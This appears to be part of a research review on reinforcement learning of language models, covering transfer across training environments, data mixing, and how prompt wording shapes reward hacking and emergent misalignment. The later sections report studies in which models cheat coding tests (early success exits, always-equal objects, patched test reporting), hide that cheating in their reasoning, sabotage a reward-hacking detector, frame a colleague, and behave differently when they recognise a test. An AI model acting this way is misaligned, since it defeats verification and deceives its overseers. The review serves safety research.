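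Similarity between environments didn't prevent these losses. ALFWorld's household chores resemble laboratory work far more than Sokoban's box-pushing puzzles do, yet training on ALFWorld cut success in the laboratory environment from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on Sokoban cut it only to 13.0%. The size of the gain in the training environment doesn't explain the pattern either. When Liu and colleagues doubled the length of the Sokoban run, the model gained more on Sokoban than the ALFWorld-trained model had gained on ALFWorld, but it still ranked above the ALFWorld- and WebShop-trained models in the other environments.

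Liu and colleagues instead point to two properties of the training environment. The first is how much information the model has to read at each step, which they measured in characters. The second is how much planning the task needs, which they measured as the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50:

| Environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Starting success rate |
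|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 18.0% |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 14.1% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 38.3% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 21.9% |

The two environments with the smallest losses score fairly high on both measures. But many explanations could fit results from only four environments, and the measure of planning is doubtful. It counts each failure as 50 steps, so it mostly reflects how often the starting model fails, and it ranks the environments in exactly the same order as their failure rates. The idea that training on hard tasks does less damage to performance on other tasks is simpler, and it fits the results about as well as the idea that planning matters.

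To test the first property, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model read in about half of the attempts, without changing the tasks. Total success in the other three environments rose by 33% for the WebShop-trained model, almost cancelling its losses, but by only 7% for the ALFWorld-trained model and 6% for the Sokoban-trained model. Distracting text therefore seems useful, and it is easy to add. It is less clear that it works by making states richer. If it did, the ALFWorld-trained model should have gained the most, because ALFWorld's states were the shortest and WebShop's were already twice as long. The added text may instead keep the model from relying on the exact layout of one environment's messages.

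The imitation stage before reinforcement learning also affected how much performance fell on other tasks. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that had skipped this stage and instead received 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. Training on Sokoban then cut its WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, whereas the model that had imitated WebShop attempts fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The pattern was reversed for Sokoban, which the imitation stage left out. After training on WebShop, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in the model with the imitation stage and stayed about the same in the other. Practice on a mixture of domains protects performance in those domains, but may make it worse in others.

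### A strategy that gives way

A model can also learn a sound method and then fail to use it on an unfamiliar task. Pang and Wang (2026) showed this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* with a puzzle in which the model reads a short program and its output, a string of digits, and has to find inputs that would produce it. The model can work backwards through the program to derive the inputs, or it can guess whole inputs and check them one by one.

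Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 programs, each of which turns many inputs into the same output. Given an output of four to six digits, the model had to find two inputs that produce it. On six new programs of the same kind, it reached about 91% accuracy and derived its answers in 85% of attempts. Pang and Wang then made the tasks harder by asking for more inputs, lengthening the output, or using programs whose input and output differ in length. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model only had to find more inputs. On the other, harder tests, the model derived its answers in fewer than half of its attempts, and most failures were loops of guessing that ran until it hit its token limit. Accuracy was 6% on the programs whose input and output differ in length.

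The model had learned and used the right method, and the reward was sound, so this differs from the familiar case of a model exploiting a flaw in the reward. But guessing could also succeed during training. A four-digit output might have 100 valid inputs among 10,000 candidates. A rollout that tests 100 random guesses then has a 63% chance of hitting at least one, compared with 1% if only one input is valid.

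Pang and Wang therefore replaced half of the training tasks with programs for which each output has exactly one valid input. These tasks aren't clearly harder than the original ones, and they resemble the harder tests less because they ask for only one answer. Accuracy on the original kind of task stayed the same. On the programs that change the length, average accuracy over three runs rose from 5.3% to 21.7%, and the share of attempts that used derivation rose from 48% to 93%. Pang and Wang's explanation is that each step of a derivation rules out many candidates, while a failed guess rules out only one, so tasks with a single answer widen the gap in reward between deriving and guessing.

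The mixed run used twice as many different programs, which alone might have improved its results. To test this, Pang and Wang trained another model on just as many programs, all with many valid inputs per output. It did no better on the harder tests than the model trained on 18 programs. Pang and Wang suspect that doubling the number of programs diluted what the model learned, because with the default 200 updates of 16 prompts each, it halves the practice on each program. In this puzzle, variety helped only when the added tasks changed which method earned the reward.

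When single-answer tasks made up three quarters of the training, the model derived its answers most often but was less accurate than with an equal mix. It made more arithmetic mistakes and sometimes gave fewer answers than the task required. Both the choice of method and the ability to carry it out have to transfer, and training can improve one without improving the other.

The effect on ordinary maths was small. The mixed model averaged 39.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 35.1% before training and 35.9% for the model trained without single-answer tasks. Nearly nine tenths of its gain over the starting model came from three competition tests with a total of 100 problems, and it did not improve on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Pang and Wang also chose their starting model to suit the experiment. They excluded Llama-3.1-8B, which reached only 27% on the basic puzzle after training, and Qwen3-4B,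 which reached 98% after 20 steps. The loss of a learned strategy may be less common in models for which the training tasks are much easier.

### All domains at once or one after another

Developers of general models must train on many domains, either together or in turn. NVIDIA (2025) reports in its Nemotron 3 white paper that it switched from separate stages to training on all tasks at once. It found joint training more stable, better overall and less prone to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring. Staged training had often made some abilities worse. With a later, larger model in the same family, NVIDIA found that training on 21 environments at once produced stable gains, while training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. The company gives no figures for the comparison.

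The severe regressions are consistent with the losses that Liu and colleagues measured. They don't contradict Surge AI's results, because Mehta and Chen tested almost entirely within each adapter's own field.

The formula at the start of this section doesn't by itself favour joint training over staged training. Suppose a unit of practice on either of two domains raises its own score by 1 point and lowers the other's by 0.2. Half a unit on each then raises both scores by 0.4 points, whether the developer mixes the domains or trains on them in turn. Joint and staged training differ because the gradients change as the model learns. In a joint run, a mastered domain gives no signal while every rollout succeeds. If its pass rate slips to 90%, 57% of its groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures, and updates from those groups push the pass rate back up. In a staged run, the earlier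 domain is no longer in the batch, so nothing corrects the decline.

The reasons for training in stages are largely practical. Some tasks take far longer than others, and in a mixed batch the short ones may have to wait for the long ones. Separate stages also let developers tune the answer length and batch size for each domain. NVIDIA itself trained the larger model on repository tasks in a separate stage, because those rollouts were slow and needed more context. It then added a stage for human preferences, which the joint training had also included. Another NVIDIA team trained its Nemotron-Cascade models on one domain after another, and reported that later stages rarely harmed performance gained in earlier ones.

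In their staged recipe for ZAYA1-8B, Washbourne and colleagues left chat until last so that the model would develop its reasoning before a reward model began scoring the style of its replies. Even this recipe mixes domains within stages. The maths and code stage was 46% maths and 54% code in its first part, and 42% maths and 58% code in its second. The recipe had no stage for multi-step tool use, where they expect the model to lag behind others. They report no run that trained on all the domains together, so the results show that staging can work, but not that it works better than joint training.

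Developers can also train a separate expert for each domain and merge them afterwards. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-27B in three domains: finding the equation behind a physical system, controlling a moving system, and finding efficient routes across a grid. They trained one expert in each domain with reinforcement learning. A fresh copy of the starting model then wrote its own answers and learned to match the relevant expert's probabilities for each token, a technique called on-policy distillation. The merged model matched all three experts.

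Training separate experts and then merging them avoids conflicts between rewards during reinforcement learning, and a developer can retrain one expert without retraining the others. But it takes an extra training stage, and the merged model was tested only on the same three domains. Chen and colleagues also give little evidence that joint training is less stable. When they trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on two games together, its reward on the second game fluctuated, but the results were otherwise similar to those from training on one game.

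### Setting the mix

Joint training requires deciding how much of each domain to include. The simplest policy is to fix the shares, as NVIDIA did while its difficulty schedule changed the prompts within each domain. Each domain's share of the learning can still vary, because only groups with mixed rewards contribute to it. If a batch is half maths and half code, and 60% of the maths groups and 20% of the code groups have mixed rewards, three quarters of the contributing groups are maths. If dynamic sampling refills the batch from a single pool, a batch of 256 groups will end up with about 192 maths groups and 64 code groups.

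To keep the shares equal, the developer has to fill each half separately. That takes about 213 maths prompts and 640 code prompts, or 853 in all, compared with 640 without separate quotas. Answer length can also shift the balance. If the training method weights all tokens equally, as DAPO does, and code answers are four times as long as maths answers, code supplies 80% of the tokens even with equal numbers of groups.

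*DUMP* adjusts the shares during training. It treats each dataset as an option in a bandit problem and gives it the score

$$\text{score}(d) = \bar{A}_d + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n+1)}{n_d+1}}$$

Here $\bar{A}_d$ is the average absolute value of the dataset's recent advantages, $n_d$ is the number of prompts drawn from it so far, and n is the total for all datasets. The second term raises the score of datasets that have rarely been sampled. The probability of drawing from a dataset is proportional to exp(score/0.1), so a dataset that scores 0.1 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn.

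With pass/fail rewards and large groups, the average size of the advantages on a prompt is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where p is its pass rate. This is 1.0 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.6 at 10% or 90%. The rule therefore favours datasets that the model gets right about half the time, as most filters do with single prompts. For example, if the model solves 50% of the prompts in one dataset and 90% in another, and the rule has drawn from both equally often, it is about 55 times as likely to draw next from the first. After 12,000 draws in total, with 1,000 from the first dataset and 100 from the second, the bonuses are 0.14 and 0.43, and the rule is only about three times as likely to draw from the first.

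The score has some of the same weaknesses as pass rates. A set of yes/no questions that the model answers by guessing would always score near the maximum. The estimate can also be noisy, since it covers only the last 300 advantages, from about 19 prompts with 16 rollouts each. And the score measures how much signal a dataset gives, but not whether training on it helps or harms performance on the others.

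*DUMP* compared the rule with drawing equally from 15 sets of logic problems, using Qwen2.5-7B. A correct answer earned 2, a wrong one −1.5, and a missing one −2. The rule raised the reward on nine sets, left two unchanged and lowered it on four. The reward rose from 0.56 to 1.02 on puzzles about seven truth-tellers and liars, and fell from 1.94 to 1.70 on LogiQA, a set of reading and logic questions. The paper reports an overall rise from 0.90 to 1.17, but its scores for the 15 sets average only 1.02 with the rule. If no answers were missing, a rise from 0.90 to 1.02 means that accuracy improved by about 3 percentage points.

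On maths problems with a 3B model, the rule improved results on two sets of older competition problems, made no difference on two newer ones, and slightly lowered the score on school maths. These results come from single runs. Liang and colleagues tested three methods of this kind with 12 seeds, and none clearly beat a fixed mix.

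## How do the wording and setting of training prompts shape the behaviour that carries over?

A reward reinforces an answer to a particular prompt, with its own layout, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The reward alone doesn't determine how the model then behaves on other prompts. Suppose a model learns to pass coding tasks by editing the test file. It might do this only when a prompt has the same layout, do it in every coding task, or become more willing to cheat at anything. All three would earn the same reward in training, so which one results depends on other things, including how the prompt presented the task.

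### Overfitting to the wording

Even an ordinary skill can depend on the wording of the prompts used to train it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with PPO in two text environments, one with household tasks and one with a grid to explore. They wrote four templates that gave the model the same information. Two listed it in different orders, one marked it with tags, and one put it in ordinary prose. After training on the first template alone, the two smaller models completed over 90% of the household tasks in that template, up from at most 45%. When they were given the prose template instead, their success fell by over 30%. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting.

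They also measured how similar the models' internal representations of two prompts were, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Two different situations in the same template scored about 0.99, while the same situation in two different templates scored 0.38 to 0.54. These figures were nearly the same before training, so reinforcement learning had neither created nor removed the dependence on format.

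Training on all four templates made success rates more consistent but kept them below the peak reached with a single template. Training on one template, with a penalty for representing the same situation differently across templates, worked better. On a fifth template that no model had seen, this method gave success rates of 92%, 86% and 76% for the three model sizes, compared with 77%, 80% and 66% after training on all four.

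Models with up to 7 billion parameters showed a similar drop. Today's much larger models have been trained on far more formats and probably cope better, but Surge AI's coding adapter produced a smaller gain in an unfamiliar harness, which suggests that the problem remains.

Developers now vary the setting along with the tasks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR on a single mix of reasoning, agent, code, safety, usability and chat environments, so no single layout accompanies every reward. But the tasks and formats vary together, so the result can't show how much the variety of format contributes. A cleaner test would compare training on the same tasks in one harness and in several, with the same total number of rollouts. Rewording also has drawbacks, because the model practises each version less and some versions may be harder, as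 the two wordings in Calendar Gym were.

### What spread from cheating on coding tasks

The wording of a prompt can also affect a model's conduct on unrelated tasks. The main evidence comes from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, deliberately let a model learn to cheat:

1. They started with a pretrained model and taught it about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through extra training on synthetic documents or through a description in the system prompt.
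2. They trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own production runs, choosing ones they knew to be exploitable.
3. They tested it during training on tasks that had nothing to do with passing coding tests.

One of the cheats ended the program with a success code before any test ran. Another returned an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. A third added a file that changed how the testing software reported failures.

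Misbehaviour on the other tests rose at the point in training when the model learned to cheat, even though no training task had rewarded that misbehaviour. When asked simple questions such as what its goals were, the model reasoned about harmful goals and then gave a harmless-looking answer in about half of its responses. When Anthropic's team asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. It also cooperated with malicious users.

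Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment, and first found it in models trained to imitate insecure code. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer an explanation. A model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but ordinary training tends to find the general version first because that version fits the training data better and is less affected by small disturbances.

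The experiment shows that cheating learned in realistic tasks can spread. Anthropic's team gave the model knowledge of the cheats and picked environments where those cheats worked, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Safety training on chat prompts

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to fix the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the usual chat-like prompts. The model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agent tasks, which they call context-dependent misalignment. Training on more varied safety prompts worked better.

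If the prompts selected for safety training and safety testing are all chat, the tests can't reveal what the training missed. A model that never misbehaves in chat but does so in 20% of agent tasks would misbehave on only 1% of a test made up of 95% chat and 5% agent tasks.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same pattern in models trained to imitate written answers, without rewards. They trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Under 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the system prompt told it to answer in a Python template, which resembled the insecure-code examples, the rate was 22.3%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 31.2%.

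Training on harmless chat reduced misalignment much more when it came after the insecure code than when the two were mixed. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python template. That was about ten times the rate without it, so an ordinary test would still have understated the misalignment.

### Permission and prohibition

MacDiarmid and colleagues also changed one line of the system prompt during reinforcement learning to present cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in over 99% of attempts, but its final misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. Calling the cheating misaligned increased the spread of misalignment. The tasks, the verifier and nearly all the rewarded behaviour were the same, which makes this the clearest evidence that the prompt affects what carries over.

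Forbidding a cheat can backfire if the verifier still rewards it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports runs with four models and five system prompts, which ranged from requesting cheating to prohibiting it. Prohibition delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. When a model is rewarded for cheating despite a prohibition, the update reinforces disobedience as well as cheating. Under the prompts that opposed cheating, the models often hid or disguised it in their written reasoning. After training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could still identify the tricks as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

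Forbidding cheating in the prompt helps if it stops the model from ever finding a way to cheat, but is risky otherwise. Fixing the verifier so that cheating fails removes the need to decide whether to forbid it. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the cheating also prevented misbehaviour from spreading to other settings.

### Inoculation prompting, step by step

The technique of asking for the unwanted behaviour in training has the name inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced it in the same month, for models that imitate given answers:

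1. Identify the unwanted behaviour in the training answers.
2. Write an instruction that asks for it.
3. Add the instruction to the training prompts, and leave the answers as they are.
4. Train as usual.
5. Remove the instruction when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems, all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. The team then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, one of them insecure code. This nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

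Wichers and colleagues trained a 7B model entirely on solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. During training, they instructed the model to write code that would work only on that test. With two of the four versions of this instruction, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than before training, presumably because it had learned syntax and instruction-following from the examples without learning to hard-code answers.

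One proposed way to choose an instruction is to measure how strongly each candidate brings out the behaviour before training. The correlation between this strength and the instruction's later benefit ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where it could be measured. Small changes in wording can matter. In one experiment, replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if..." made the instruction much less effective.

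In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers with the instruction in the prompt, so the instruction also changes which answers can be reinforced. A model with permission to cheat will usually start cheating sooner. Wichers and colleagues suggest sampling answers with the ordinary prompt and adding the instruction only for the update. This keeps the instruction from encouraging cheating, but the model then trains on answers it wrote for a different prompt.

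### Why asking for bad behaviour might prevent it

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. A simple model shows how this could work. Let the probability of the behaviour be

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g+s)}}$$

where g is the model's general tendency and s is the effect of the current prompt. Imitating one example of the behaviour raises g in proportion to 1 − p. If the behaviour has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it, the push on g falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

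GRPO keeps reinforcing cheating until every rollout in a group cheats. Raising the cheating rate from 1% to 99% requires g + s to increase by 9.2, while raising it from 90% to 99% requires an increase of only 2.4. If the whole increase goes into g, the general tendency to cheat, then a prompt that permits cheating, and so starts the rate at 90% instead of 1%, reduces the change in g by about three quarters.

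Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, apply the same idea without an instruction. They train a small set of added weights on the unwanted behaviour, freeze it, attach it while a second set learns the task, and then discard it. This method doesn't depend on wording, which fits the reduced-pressure explanation.

Another explanation is that the instruction changes what cheating implies. People's writing associates cheating with dishonesty and ill will, so a model that learns to cheat may also become more likely to show those traits. If the prompt permits the trick, using it does not imply them. In a comment on the post *Inoculation prompting*, someone who worked on Wichers and colleagues' project gives a related explanation in which the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training creates no pressure to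 strengthen a cheating persona.

An experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. Before reinforcement learning, Llama-3.3-70B was trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults, instead of being given permission in the prompt. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even in debates and under hostile questioning, and learned to cheat sooner in reinforcement learning. Misalignment also spread more. On a scale from 0 to 1, runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. It should have spread less if only the distance to full cheating mattered.

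The documents had already raised misalignment on one of the tests before reinforcement learning began, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out. They suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it. But documents could create a new link. Given documents that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. Reduced pressure may be part of how inoculation works, but what the model associates with cheating seems to matter too.

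### Replications and failures

Jose and Stastny also repeated Anthropic's main comparison, with five runs for each condition. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. Those trained with an instruction that described reward hacking as aligned behaviour also cheated, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

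The comparison between models that cheated with and without the instruction is sound. The group that never cheated is harder to interpret because it trained on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed. If the tests in that version were still wrong, every rollout failed and GRPO had almost no training signal.

Other results vary with the behaviour and the model:

| Source | What the researchers measured | Result |
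|---|---|---|
| *Countdown-Code* (2026) | Cheating on number puzzles by two Qwen models | Near 100% with the instruction, almost none after its removal |
| *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* | Emergent misalignment in three 6.9B models | Fell from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% |
| *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* | Correcting users' false claims about maths | Rarely produced a genuine correction |

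The failure on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes, shows a limit of inoculation. Instructing a model to agree during training can keep it from learning the habit, but the model also has to learn to work out the right answer, which the instruction doesn't teach.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, had less success reproducing Anthropic's experiment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes their attempt, which used open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but misalignment spread inconsistently. In one of the worst runs, the misalignment rate averaged 12.8% across six tests, and one test accounted for 84% of that score. In that test, the model could frame a human colleague for a compliance violation to gain influence, and it did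 so in 65% of attempts.

They then tried six wordings on the 7B Olmo model, ranging from forbidding cheating to requesting it. The model learned to cheat with all six, and did so soonest when asked to. Inoculation prompts brought no clear benefit, and runs that used them had the highest misalignment rates on two tests. But each wording had only one run, and misalignment averaged 4.3% in a comparable run without inoculation, which left little to prevent. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's result, and stronger evidence that the spread of misalignment depends on the model and the training recipe.

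Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, raise the more general objection that any fixed sentence in the training prompts can become a cue, so that the model shows what it learned only when the sentence is present. In several of their seven experiments, irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus or a fictional job, also suppressed what the model had learned. Inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted behaviour along with the unwanted. Replacing the one sentence with thousands of paraphrases restored the wanted behaviour, but usually some of the unwanted behaviour too.

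So some of the apparent benefit of inoculation comes from changing the prompt between training and testing. Not all of it does, because irrelevant instructions did much worse than relevant ones in both of the original papers. Riché and Warncke mostly used one run per condition and can't say how much of the benefit comes from the prompt change. Like Tan and Wichers, they studied only imitation.

According to Alex Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, general permission worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas imitation needed instructions that described the specific misbehaviour. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model produces its cheats with the instruction in its prompt, so they already fit the instruction. In imitation, somebody else wrote the answers, and a vague instruction may not make the model any more likely to produce them.

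### Behaviour that returns on cue

Inoculation doesn't erase what the model learned. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about writing code could still bring out broad misalignment in models inoculated against insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues examined this more closely and found that some of the cues that bring out misalignment are surprisingly harmless in themselves.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question had the same unusual format as those examples. The researchers then added an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", to the training prompts. Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so close to 100% of the time when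 the system prompt contained that sentence. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many answers. The wording of the inoculation prompt matters a great deal, since a different one left far fewer cues that triggered the persona.

These models imitated answers from elsewhere. To get closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write its own false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on them. When the trained model was given the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. Training on self-generated answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem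 but did not eliminate it.

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show that Anthropic's inoculated models have the same weakness. If they do, a programmer could trigger the unwanted behaviour by innocently writing that the code only has to pass the tests, which is close to the wording of an inoculation prompt. Developers who use the technique should test the model with the training instruction, with paraphrases of it and with its opposite. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that part of the protection persisted even with the instruction present, which is somewhat reassuring.

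### Do artificial tasks teach models to recognise tests?

If a model can tie its behaviour to one sentence, it might also tie it to signs that a task is artificial. It might learn to behave well whenever it recognises a test, which would make the results of safety tests too optimistic. It might also learn that actions in a certain kind of setting have no real consequences, and then treat a real system as another exercise.

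*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which leading models, when asked, distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists cues that a prompt is a test, including multiple-choice options, stiff and formal questions, and benchmarks that the model remembers. As its title indicates, the cues shift from format to context in larger models. RLVR prompts share many of the listed cues, because a verifier needs a fixed answer format and a closed task.

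Better formatting may not be enough to hide a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. The institute summarised real tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reran them in its test software. Suspicion that appears only in the rerun comes from the environment, while suspicion that appears in a sabotage scenario but not in an ordinary task in the same software comes from the task. The institute notes that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, since many high-stakes tasks are ones that models probably don't yet do in practice.

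The effect of this awareness on behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises several experiments that altered a model's awareness of being tested. In some, this changed how often the model acted covertly or unsafely, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in the written reasoning of open models had little or no effect on their answers.

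Golechha and colleagues put 24 sentences before the system prompt of a model that had learned to cheat. Sentences about being evaluated reduced its misalignment more than sentences telling it to behave well. In one test, the judge rated as aligned every response whose reasoning mentioned being tested. On a model that had not learned to cheat, sentences about evaluation slightly raised misalignment, by up to 1.9 points. Golechha and colleagues used small samples and only two models, and they are not confident in the result.

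All of this concerns how finished models behave. It is still a conjecture that artificial training tasks cause test awareness, but it is plausible because inoculation shows that training can attach behaviour to features of the prompt. There is even less direct support for the idea that these tasks teach models to treat real systems as exercises. The reward may matter more than realism. In a mock company, emailing the wrong client doesn't lower the model's reward unless the verifier checks for it. Surge AI's office-work adapter, whose training penalised forbidden changes, broke fewer rules.

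A direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same rewards, one in a realistic setting and the other in an obviously artificial one. Researchers could then compare how well the copies recognise tests, and how carefully each acts when a system looks real and when it looks like a mock-up.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that uses such cues deliberately. Its training prompts carry a label describing how the model's answers will be evaluated. The model is meant to learn how its behaviour should differ between labels, so that a label for stricter evaluation produces better behaviour than the training feedback could reward directly. The evidence so far is two small proof-of-concept experiments.
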